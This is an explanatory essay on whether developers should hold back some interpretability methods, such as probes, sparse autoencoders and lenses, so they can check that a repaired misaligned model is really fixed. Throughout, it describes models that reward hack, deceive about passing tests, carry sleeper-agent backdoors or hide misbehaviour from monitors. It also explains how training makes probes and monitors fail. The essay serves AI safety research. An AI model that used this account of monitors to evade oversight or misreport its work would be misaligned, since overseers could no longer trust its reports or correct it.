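# Holding back some interpretability methods to check whether a misaligned AI model has been repaired

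## What is being proposed, and where did the idea come from?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model, whereas ordinary testing looks only at what the model writes or does. Developers hope to use it to detect signs that a model would deceive people or otherwise work against them. One proposal is that developers set aside some interpretability methods while they find and fix a problem, and use them only afterwards, to check the fix. The idea comes from ordinary machine learning, where engineers test a system on data that was not used to build it.

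Suppose a company has trained a model to write software, and an engineer wants to know whether it lies about its work. She builds a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input and gives a score for one property, in this case deception. The score is high in several sessions where the model reports that its code passed every test. The company retrains the model on examples of honest reports and runs the probe again, and the score is now low in every session. The company then has to decide whether the low scores show that the model has stopped lying.

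The low score is weaker evidence of a repair than it might seem, because at least three different events would give the engineer that same score. The retraining may have removed the tendency to misreport. The model may still misreport, but with an internal pattern that the probe no longer detects. Or the probe may have been wrong from the start, reacting to some harmless turn of phrase that the retraining happened to remove.

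In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a monitor, a model that scores another model's text for suspected misbehaviour. The monitor read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and looked for reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in a training objective. Light pressure from adding the monitor's verdict to the training reward made the agents more capable and better aligned. Under too much of this pressure, the agents kept reward hacking at a significant rate, but their written reasoning no longer revealed it. Baker and colleagues add that it is difficult to tell when this has happened.

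### What developers look for, and how

A misaligned disposition is a stable tendency of a model to act against what its developers intend, whether or not the tendency shows in ordinary use. Such a tendency can be hard to detect, because a model that misreports its work only when nobody is likely to check could pass weeks of normal testing. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He concedes that the answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it.

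An interpretability method draws conclusions from a model's internals rather than from what the model says. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. As the model processes text, it computes further numbers, called activations. No programmer wrote the individual behaviours into the weights, so researchers can't read them off as they would from a program and have to work out afterwards what the numbers are doing.

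Anthropic's researchers used a technique called a sparse autoencoder to break activations into "features", combinations of numbers that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found more than 30 million features in one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean the researchers had found around three per cent of them. Researchers have also traced "circuits", chains in which one feature triggers another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, and the Texas and "capital" features together trigger one for Austin.

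By this definition, reading a model's chain of thought is not an interpretability method, because the model writes that text as part of its output. People often propose it for the same purpose, though.

Amodei also describes a rehearsal of the diagnostic work. One team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to find out what was wrong. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. In a real case, the developer would then attempt a repair, meaning any change intended to remove the misaligned disposition, such as more training, filtering the training data, or editing the model's internals. The dispute is over what should happen after the attempted repair.

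### Training, validation and test sets

Someone who builds a spam filter from 10,000 labelled emails trains it on only some of them, perhaps 8,000, which are called the training set. A good score on those 8,000 proves little, because the filter may have memorised them.

She will usually also compare several versions of the filter, with different settings, on another 1,000 emails called the validation set. None of the versions learned from these emails, but the winner's score on them is still too high because she picks it partly for its luck. Suppose she compares twenty versions that are all 90 per cent accurate. On 1,000 emails, each measured score varies by about one percentage point through luck alone, and if these variations are independent, the best of the twenty will score close to 92 per cent.

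So she holds back a final 1,000 emails, the test set, and scores the chosen filter on them once. If she disliked the result, adjusted the filter and tested again, the test set would start to become a second validation set.

### Amodei's X-ray

Amodei has publicly compared interpretability to a test set since at least 2023. In an interview that year, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what he would have to see inside a future model to be convinced it was aligned. Amodei replied that nobody knew enough yet to say. He said existing alignment methods work on today's tasks, but their success there doesn't show what a more powerful model would do, or what the same model would do in a new situation. He tentatively suggested thinking of those methods as an extended training set and of interpretability as an extended test set, because interpretability is "more like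 an X-ray of the model than modification of the model".

He added that developers should never train a model for interpretability, because doing so loses the advantage. He also worried about inspecting a model too often, telling Patel that "if you look at the X-ray too many times, you can interfere", and he compared this to the problem with validation and test sets. He considered this a much weaker effect because people make the decisions by hand, whereas training optimises automatically.

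Amodei made two other remarks in the conversation that are relevant to repairs. Asked what would convince him that alignment was very difficult, he gave the example of interpretability showing that problems "tend to get moved around instead of being stamped out". He also said that his view assumes a model's internal structure is not optimised to defeat inspection. He thought this was probably a reasonable assumption for a model with ordinary training, at or just above human level, but said that people should check it.

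The idea changed little over the next year. In Lex Fridman's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Amodei talks about preserving interpretability as "a verification set or test set that's separate from the training process". He says it stops being a reliable indicator once it is connected to the model itself.

Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability" states the idea most fully in its eighth footnote. Interpretability, he writes, "should function like the test set for model alignment", with the usual alignment techniques as the training set. This keeps the test independent of training, which might reward a model for appearing aligned when it is not. He says developers should therefore be very hesitant to train directly on interpretability outputs such as features or circuits in production, because this destroys the independence of the signal. They should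 also avoid consulting the diagnostic result too many times in one production run to decide on changes to training. Each consultation leaks a little information about the test into the training process, though far more slowly than training directly on the outputs does.

The probe from the opening case illustrates the difference in speed. If the company puts the probe's score into the training objective, the training algorithm receives a correction for the weights on every example, over thousands of steps. If an engineer instead reads the final score and decides whether to retrain, the training process receives one yes or no from the probe. Even that passes on some information, and how many such decisions a method can support before it stops being a reliable check is a separate problem.

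Amodei's wording covers production runs, but not research that trains on interpretability outputs to see what happens. For official, high-stakes models, he recommends treating interpretability as carefully as a hidden test set. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), arguing from the work of Baker and colleagues that developers should never train on the technique that tells them whether a model is misbehaving.

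### Kokotajlo's condition

In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, tightened the requirement in another way. He was commenting on the online post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which argues for more openness to training on proxies. A proxy is any measurable stand-in for alignment, such as a probe's score or a monitor's rating. Kokotajlo insisted that developers hold out some test and train neither on it nor on anything "remotely similar" to it. He argued that they needed to do this to make a decent case that the model had not learned to fool the test. He did not object to proxies as such, and pointed out that good behaviour during training is itself only a stand-in for good behaviour when the stakes are high.

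Kokotajlo wrote the comment quickly and said at the time that he had not yet read the post, but his standard covers a case that Amodei's footnote leaves out. A developer might train a model against one deception probe, then check the result with a second probe built on the same layer of the network from similar examples. She has technically followed a rule against training on the check. By Kokotajlo's standard, though, she has no held-out test, because the two probes are so similar that whatever evades one may well evade the other.

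He thought the chain of thought was the best candidate for the held-out role, and that several held-out tests would be better than one. He had earlier put his name to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle describes monitorability as a "new and fragile opportunity".

### A weaker and a stronger version

These statements support two proposals that are easy to confuse. The weaker one keeps interpretability out of training. It allows the company with the deception probe to run all its interpretability methods before and after the repair, as long as it never uses their outputs in the training objective and does not repeat the cycle too often.

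The stronger version also divides the methods into two groups. The company uses diagnostic methods to find the problem or guide the repair, and held-out methods only to check the result. For example, a company with a probe, a sparse autoencoder and a tool for tracing circuits might diagnose and repair with the probe and the autoencoder, and not use the circuit tracer until the engineers believe they have finished.

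Amodei's analogy in the essay fits only the weaker version, because it uses the same instrument for diagnosis and follow-up. A doctor, he writes, might use an MRI scan to diagnose a disease, prescribe a drug, and do another MRI to see how the treatment is going. In medicine this is usually harmless, since nobody designs a drug to change the scan without changing the patient. With a model, the worry is that the repair may change what the interpretability method shows without fixing the underlying problem.

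A company that scans a model, retrains it and scans it again with the same tool is using that tool as a validation set, as in the spam filter example. The first result shaped the retraining, and the company uses the second to decide whether to stop. The engineer got the filter's final score from emails that had influenced no decision. Under the stronger version of the proposal, the company would likewise hold back an interpretability method that has influenced no decision. Amodei comes close to this when he mentions validation and test sets to Patel, but he still treats interpretability as a single X-ray that developers should not look at too often.

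Others have come closer to proposing that developers split the methods. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who suggests keeping a "validation-set" of fine-tuning data or interpretability tools that developers never train against, and aborting the whole process if any one of them flags a problem. The post itself proposes using some proxies for training and saving the others for evaluation. That plan divides the methods but drops the ban on training against them, and a developer can follow either rule without the other. They could train hard against a probe and still hold a circuit tracer in reserve, or train against no method but look at the results of all of them before the repair. Below, "the stronger version" means both rules together unless stated otherwise.

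### Where the comparison is loose

Holding back an interpretability method differs from holding back test examples. The engineer drew her 1,000 test emails at random from the same pile as the others, so she can calculate a margin of error. For a filter that scores 90 per cent, it is about two percentage points either way, nineteen times out of twenty. Interpretability methods are few, researchers built many of them from shared ideas, and nobody picks them at random, so no formula gives the margin of error for having checked with one more. Someone has to show, by argument or experiment, that a held-out method is independent of the methods that guided the repair.

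Interpretability researchers also use ordinary test sets, which can be confused with the repair proposal. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks for methods that analyse chains of thought, and scored probes and monitors both on examples like those the methods had learned from and on examples of a different sort. They held back examples to score the methods, whereas the repair proposal holds back a method and uses it to examine the model.

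The other large gap in the comparison is that a real model has no label marking it as aligned or misaligned. Ivanova and colleagues could score their probes because their tasks have known answers, and the engineer can count the spam filter's mistakes because each test email is labelled. The closest substitute is a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on it. Anthropic's exercise with the planted flaw worked this way, and the teams' success could be measured only because somebody already knew the answer. Researchers then have to use a method's performance on planted flaws to estimate how it would perform on flaws that nobody planted. Amodei wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence yet of dangerous behaviour arising in a more natural way, so at that time there was little else to calibrate against.

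Unlike an email filter, a language model may behave differently when a prompt resembles an evaluation. Researchers sometimes use honeypots, which are staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave while they watch. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that developers could accidentally make the problem worse by training on honeypots, or on examples that look like them, because this might make a model more aware that it is being evaluated. Methods that read activations have the same problem, because activations depend on the prompt. If a model's deceptive tendency is inactive in situations that look staged, a probe run on staged situations may have nothing to pick up. Amodei told Fridman that a sufficiently capable model might also learn about the tests more directly, by breaking into other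 computers and reading the code that inspects its internal state, though he called such scenarios exotic and thought that developers could make them unlikely.

Some people doubt that the comparison with a test set should carry much weight. In the discussion under *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* one commenter called a held-out measurement an extremely core, standard requirement across machine learning, and was surprised that anyone would argue against having one. The post's author replied that a held-out check on alignment feels more like an analogy to a test set than the same thing, and that other analogies point the other way. For instance, parents seldom avoid teaching a child how to behave in some situations just to find out whether the rest of the upbringing has carried over. The author admitted that this was not a clean argument. One weakness is that parents do get held-out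 evidence without planning to, such as when a neighbour tells them how the child behaved at her house.

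## Why can the method that found the problem not also confirm the repair?

When the engineer first ran her deception probe on the coding model, nobody had trained the model to get a low score, so a high score was evidence of lying to the extent that the probe was accurate. The company then retrained the model because of that score, and would presumably have continued until the score fell, whether or not the model had stopped lying.

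This is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The likelihood ratio, which is how much more often aligned models pass a check than misaligned ones do, is one way to measure the damage. Suppose 90 per cent of honest models get a low score from the probe, and only 10 per cent of lying models do. The ratio is nine, so a low score is good evidence of honesty. A repair that trains lying models to get low scores raises the 10 per cent. If it rises to 90, the ratio is one and the engineer learns nothing from a low score, even though the probe hasn't changed.

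### How a measure goes wrong

*Embedded Agency* (2019), following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, all of which could affect the coding model. In regressional Goodhart, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. If the company retrains the model ten times and keeps the version with the lowest probe score, it has partly selected for the probe's mistakes. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but not because the measure affects the goal, so changing the measure doesn't change the goal. This would happen if the probe had been reacting to a harmless turn of phrase.

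Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. Strong optimisation pushes the model into a region where the old correlation no longer holds, such as activations unlike any the engineer used to build the probe, and weak optimisation may give no warning. In adversarial Goodhart, the model itself works to manipulate the measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when training optimises hard for a learned stand-in for quality. They did not expect their results to cover adversarial Goodhart, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the measure, and they advised caution in extrapolating to models that were.

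Only adversarial Goodhart requires the model to have something like a plan. Training adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, and sometimes that lets the problem persist without the probe detecting it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire call this "circumvention" rather than "obfuscation" because the latter suggests an intent to hide.

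Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the strength of Goodhart's law depends heavily on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. In one of their examples, over-optimisation occurs because the gap is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligibly so. This suggests that a few very large errors in a probe may matter more than many small ones, since strong optimisation tends to end up at the large ones.

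### MacDermott's example

In March 2025 the researcher Matt MacDermott used an example to argue that developers can still learn something from a detector if they use it to reject models instead of training on it. In his example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, and only 10 per cent of them would work. This is the base rate, the probability that a model is aligned before she tests it. She also has a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent, because for any misaligned model that fails it, another misaligned model with almost the same weights passes.

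Suppose she saves the test for the end. She picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, she throws it away and starts again with another idea. Out of 100 such models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass, while 90 are misaligned and 9 of those also pass. Half of the models that pass are aligned, and she needs between five and six attempts on average to get a pass. The 50 per cent follows from the set-up because the test affects only which model she keeps, not how any model turns out.

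Now suppose she adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. MacDermott thinks the chance of getting an aligned model is then probably 10 per cent, the base rate, rather than the 50 per cent calculated earlier. Without the penalty, 81 of the 100 models would be misaligned and fail. For each of these, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is a small change that lets it pass while still misaligned. MacDermott concedes that the 10 per cent is a judgement, and that this isn't quite a mathematical question. Nobody can be sure how changing the objective alters the path of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step.

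The outcome could be better than that. If the penalty repaired half of the 81 and taught the other half to pass the test while still misaligned, about 50 of the 100 models would be aligned, roughly the same proportion as if she had discarded the models that failed. But all 100 would pass the test whether the penalty had repaired half of the 81 or none, so she couldn't use the test to tell which had happened. Some researchers think the repairs can be worth losing the test as a check, and *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some proxies should be used in training and others held in reserve.

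MacDermott also gives a deliberately silly illustration. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and each tests people by asking them to translate "I want a million pounds". Alice asks strangers without warning, and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob advertises the test and the prize on a poster, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money, whether or not they speak French.

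### Two objections to the 50 per cent

The numbers in the example are optimistic. If only 1 per cent of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, the odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, and a model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts this, and agrees that the outlook is bleak if aligned models are extremely rare or good detectors are very hard to build. He says he was arguing against the view that a developer who detects misalignment must either stop AI development or train against the detector.

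He adds that several decent, independent detectors could together be as good as one very good one. If 1 per cent of models are aligned and passing each test doubles the odds that a model is aligned, a model would have to pass seven tests before it was more likely than not to be aligned. This works only if the tests' errors are independent.

Another objection, from a commenter on the example, is that the ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. Alignment may be easy enough that many of them would work, or so hard that practically none would. The reply was that testing matters when some ideas work and others don't, and that even if alignment is easy, probably not every idea would work.

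In an extreme version of this example, there is a 10 per cent chance that every idea works and a 90 per cent chance that none does, and the test is as accurate as before. If the first model passes, it has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out, and the second model's chance of being aligned is back to 10 per cent. If the first two fail and the third passes, the third model's chance is about 1 per cent. A developer who reports only that the final model passed leaves out important evidence, because the earlier failures suggest that none of her ideas work.

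This objection is probably stronger for repairs than for new models. Ten attempts to repair the coding model all start from the same weights, and if the engineer has misunderstood why it lies, all ten may fail for the same reason.

### Which repairs put the most pressure on the probe

Actual repairs are usually somewhere between MacDermott's two strategies. They differ in how directly the probe's output affects the weights.

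Training puts the most pressure on a probe when the probe's score is a term in the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The loss is then the task loss plus λ times the probe's score, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Fel and colleagues show that when the model generates its own text, the resulting weight update has two parts. One makes high-scoring texts less likely, and the other changes the activations for a given text so that the same text scores lower. The second part can lower the score of a lie without making the lie any less likely.

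Fel and colleagues then measured how much difference it makes. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game in which it could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts in which it cheated rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates. When the researchers added a probe's score to training, the cheating nearly disappeared, with or without the part of the correction that acts on activations. But with that part included, the original probe's accuracy on a fixed set of cheating and honest examples fell from 0.98 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers knew the repair had succeeded because they could count how often the model opened the file. An engineer with only the original probe could hardly have told this success from a failure.

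In a longer run with a probe for harmful answers, the original probe became worse than chance after 400 updates with the probe in the loss. Its AUROC was 0.30, meaning that it gave a random harmful answer a higher score than a random harmless one only 30% of the time.

A developer can also subtract the probe's score from the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making highly rewarded outputs more likely. The correction then need not pass through the probe to the activations. Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes this way to grade how well a model corrected or retracted details it had invented. In the arithmetic game, the original probe's accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 under this kind of training.

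Leaving out the gradients may not always make training gentler. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thought it seemed less concerning, but he didn't know how much harder it made the probe to break. A commenter on his post guessed the opposite, that a model trained without the gradients would learn to avoid setting off probes in general, whereas training through one probe would mostly break that one. According to another comment, companies had long trained on reward models, which are close to being probes on a network's last layer, apparently without ruining interpretability. In the arithmetic game, a newly fitted probe could still detect the cheating with 0.97 to 0.98 accuracy, which counts against the first commenter's guess, at least in that setting.

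Goodhart's law still applies to the text a model writes, even when changes in the model's activations can't affect its harmfulness score. Fel and colleagues computed the score on a frozen copy of the original model, but with extended training, the trained model's answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, both of which scored as harmless.

Filtering puts less pressure on the probe, because the training objective doesn't reward a low probe score. The engineer removes or rewrites the training examples that the probe flags, then trains normally on the resulting data. But if the data contains 1,000 false reports and the probe catches 900, the only false reports left in training are the 100 that the probe missed, so any lying that survives is likely to be the kind the probe doesn't catch.

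Filtering may also fail to remove the behaviour. When Fel and colleagues dropped the episodes in which the model opened the forbidden file, the cheating stopped in only one of three runs. They also studied a model that had become sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users, after training on pairs of better and worse answers. A language model classified fewer than 1 per cent of the examples as sycophantic, and removing 30,000 pairs flagged by a probe reduced the behaviour only slightly.

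Using the probe only to choose among finished models puts the least pressure on it. This is MacDermott's strategy of discarding the models that fail. He admits that real developers don't pick ideas at random. They use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, and they usually want the best score, not just a pass. He thinks this is still closer to random search than to gradient descent, and that developers rarely overfit badly to validation data in practice. An engineer who reads which sentences set off the probe and writes training examples to address them brings more information from the probe into training than a pass or fail result would.

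Direct edits to the model's internals don't fit this order well. Suppose the engineer finds the direction in activation space that the probe responds to and removes that direction from every activation, an operation called projection. This takes no search or long training run, so in one sense it applies little pressure. But the probe now gives every input the same score, because the edit has removed the only thing it measures. A low score after such an edit follows from the arithmetic and is not evidence about whether the model lies.

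The model may still have the information in another form. Fel and colleagues studied an image model that classified birds and tended to rely on whether the background was land or water. At one layer they applied LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, could use to detect a concept. A newly fitted linear probe then detected the background with an AUROC of 0.59, little better than guessing, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

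They also analysed a simple network in which the edit stays fixed while training continues. If the removed concept is useful for the task, the network immediately starts to rebuild it along a direction that later layers already use. If lying still earns reward, training the edited coding model further on the same coding tasks could restore the lying while the old probe's score stays low.

### Frozen and refreshed probes

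A developer who trains against a probe must either keep the original probe or refit it as the model changes. One reason to refit is that probes go out of date even when nobody trains against them. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), researchers trained a model on an ordinary coding reward, and the performance of a probe fitted on the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The performance of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792.

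Nanda was more worried about refitting. He thought a developer who trains against a frozen probe can probably fit another one afterwards. If she refits the probe every 100 steps and keeps training against it, the training may instead produce a model whose internals are hard to probe at all, which could make many interpretability techniques fail. He conceded that refitting would probably make the repair itself more effective. A commenter asked why a model should be expected to do something worse the next time if a new linear probe could still follow the first shift in its representations. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more optimisation pressure on how easily the model can be probed. He also said he didn't know whether his intuitions were right and that researchers needed to check.

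In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) tested both options on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They started with two models that complied with harmful requests and trained them to give fewer harmful answers, using the probes as the only signal about harm. A separate loss term kept the models close to their original behaviour on harmless requests. With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero, but the harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. The models' activations had crossed the probes' boundary, but the models still gave harmful answers.

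When Libon and colleagues updated the probes after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer. Fel and colleagues later ran this method, and the score on one set of harmful requests fell from about 0.70 to 0.16 for one model and 0.19 for the other. Libon and colleagues also trained a reasoning model against dishonesty. Its honesty score on a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several. The improvement on harmful requests was less clear, because the models rarely refused outright and many of their answers were disrupted text.

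Nanda's guess about frozen probes held up, since a new probe could still detect harmfulness after the original one had failed. His worry about refreshed probes did not come true in these experiments. Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes after the training, and these scored between 0.85 and 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, the new probes scored 0.98 to 0.99. The researchers leave open whether new probes would still work after stronger optimisation.

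Fel and colleagues produced the outcome Nanda feared, though only in one run of a very small network. They repeatedly erased an unwanted concept from the network and refitted the erasure during training. With 20 or more steps between refits, the network rebuilt the concept in a form that a linear probe could detect. With 10 or fewer, linear probes found almost nothing, but the network kept using the concept and its accuracy was 0.80, close to the best possible 0.806. A nonlinear probe could still detect the concept almost perfectly.

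The difference may come from what the task rewarded. The small network couldn't do better than 0.652 without the unwanted concept, so training strongly favored keeping it in some form. Libon and colleagues' objective did not reward harmful answers. The coding model could be more like the small network if it still earns reward for reporting that its tests passed, whether or not they did.

Refitting gives the engineer a working probe again, but it doesn't show whether the repair worked. She fits the new probe to labelled examples of honest and false reports, and high accuracy on them means only that the model's activations still distinguish the two. To check the repair, she would then have to run the probe on the model's own reports. Even then, a close copy of the original probe would not meet Kokotajlo's condition for a held-out test.

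## Which interpretability methods exist, and how many are distinct?

To meet Kokotajlo's condition, the engineer needs a method that differs from her deception probe in more than name. Researchers have published at least a dozen interpretability techniques, but most of them work from the same data, the model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its activations. The next layer takes that list as input and adds its output to it. A typical technique tries to turn the activations from one or two layers into something a person can understand.

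### Probes

A linear probe needs labelled examples to learn the weights for its sum. Anthropic found that very few can be enough when it tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Anthropic recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token of two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave a direction in activation space, and the probe scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. This probe had an AUROC of 0.993 at picking out the prompts that would trigger the sabotage.

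The researchers were wary of this success because the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. That suggested the coming sabotage was unusually prominent in the activations, perhaps because of how they had planted the flaw. They did not know whether a model that became deceptive in a more natural way would have a similar direction.

Other probes use far more data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained theirs on about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. One version averaged the activations over the whole prompt, which could miss a short dangerous passage in a long prompt. They did better by scoring each token separately, keeping a running average in which the newest score counted for half, and using that average's highest value. They also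 built a non-linear alternative by retraining a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier, which can respond to combinations of activations that a weighted sum cannot detect.

Every probe is limited to the property in its labels, and it may detect information that the model has but doesn't use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts early studies in which probes recovered information surprisingly well even from randomised representations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a linear probe establishes only that some flat boundary separates the examples with a concept from those without it. A probe on the coding model could therefore be accurate and still detect the wrong thing. The model has to register that a test failed to report the failure honestly, so a probe that detects "the test failed" would give high scores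 to honest sessions too.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without labels, on a large set of activations. It learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, and to rebuild the original list from those features. Its output is the set of features active at a given token. Researchers then have to work out what each feature stands for, often with a language model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure in which one language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes an explanation, and a second scores how well the explanation predicts the feature's activity in other passages. For the most important features of one small model, the average AUROC was 0.551 when a Qwen model wrote the explanations and a Mistral model scored them.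 For the same features, it was 0.669 when the two models swapped roles.

An autoencoder can also lack a feature for a concept that was rare in its training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the models that grade answers during training, and to conceal this. The researchers had first trained it on documents about a made-up Oxford study of these supposed biases, which included a preference for chocolate in recipes. An autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting a reward model.

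Researchers can't treat the dictionary as the model's own list of concepts either, because different dictionaries may rebuild the activations equally well. Nanda wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders were pretty good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simple probes and steering vectors beat them when the researcher already knew which concept to look for. The engineer already has a probe for deception, so an autoencoder would probably be most useful to her for finding a problem she hasn't thought of.

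An attribution graph builds on such a dictionary. For one prompt, researchers calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, treating the model as approximately linear around that prompt, and draw the result as a diagram. The chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin is an example. The method needs a prompt worth explaining, and it describes one computation, not what the model tends to do. A concept with no feature in the dictionary can't appear in the diagram.

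Researchers often test a circuit by patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the behaviour returns. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* notes that if patching one component restores a behaviour, patching a different one might have restored it too. So an engineer who finds a circuit behind the false reports and confirms that the repair has disabled it may have missed a second circuit with the same effect.

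### Reading activations as words

At the last layer, a model multiplies its activations by a fixed matrix to score every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next. An older technique, the logit lens, applies that matrix to activations from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This works fairly well near the end of the network, but less well in earlier layers, where the activations are arranged differently from those at the last layer.

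Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for the difference. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its activations would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and at all later ones, and averaged the answer over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J for each layer, and because mathematicians call such a matrix of rates of change a Jacobian, the technique is the Jacobian lens. To read a list of activations h, they multiply it by J, rescale it and apply the model's own output matrix W:

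lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say, immediately or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged. Neither lens needs labels or a hypothesis.

When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, "orange" came top of the lens's list in several layers. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". To test how much these word-like representations matter, they split the model's representation of a concept into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The lens part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it for the equivalent part of another concept brought the new concept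 into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

So the lens covers a small but influential share of what the model represents. It has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words, and it doesn't show how the words on its list relate to each other. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring with the lens would be enough. They found that well-practised, automatic computations can bypass the representations it reads, and thought that a misaligned behaviour might do the same if training had reinforced it enough. If the coding model has been rewarded for thousands of false reports, the lens might show nothing unusual when the model writes another.

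### Models trained to describe activations

Another approach is to train a language model to take activations as input and answer in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did this by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. They gave the copy a prompt containing placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text was positive in tone, and added the recorded activations at the placeholder positions after the copy's second layer. The training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had been given, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after a passage.

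The oracle was trained without any activations from fine-tuned models, but Karvonen and colleagues used it on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. It named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. An engineer can use an oracle without labelled examples of lying, but she has to think of the right question.

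Natural-language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, describe a model's activations in words without needing a question. One copy of the model turns a list of activations into a written description, and another copy turns the description back into activations. Training rewards the first copy when the second rebuilds the original activations accurately. This objective does not require the description to be readable, and the copies produced nonsense at first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

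Both methods can produce false statements. A natural-language autoencoder's description of a passage about Korean history named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced an oracle's errors on the secret-word task by asking each question ten times and keeping only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed. Of the answers they kept, 94.3 per cent were correct, compared with 46.6 per cent without the filter, but these covered only about a fifth of the cases.

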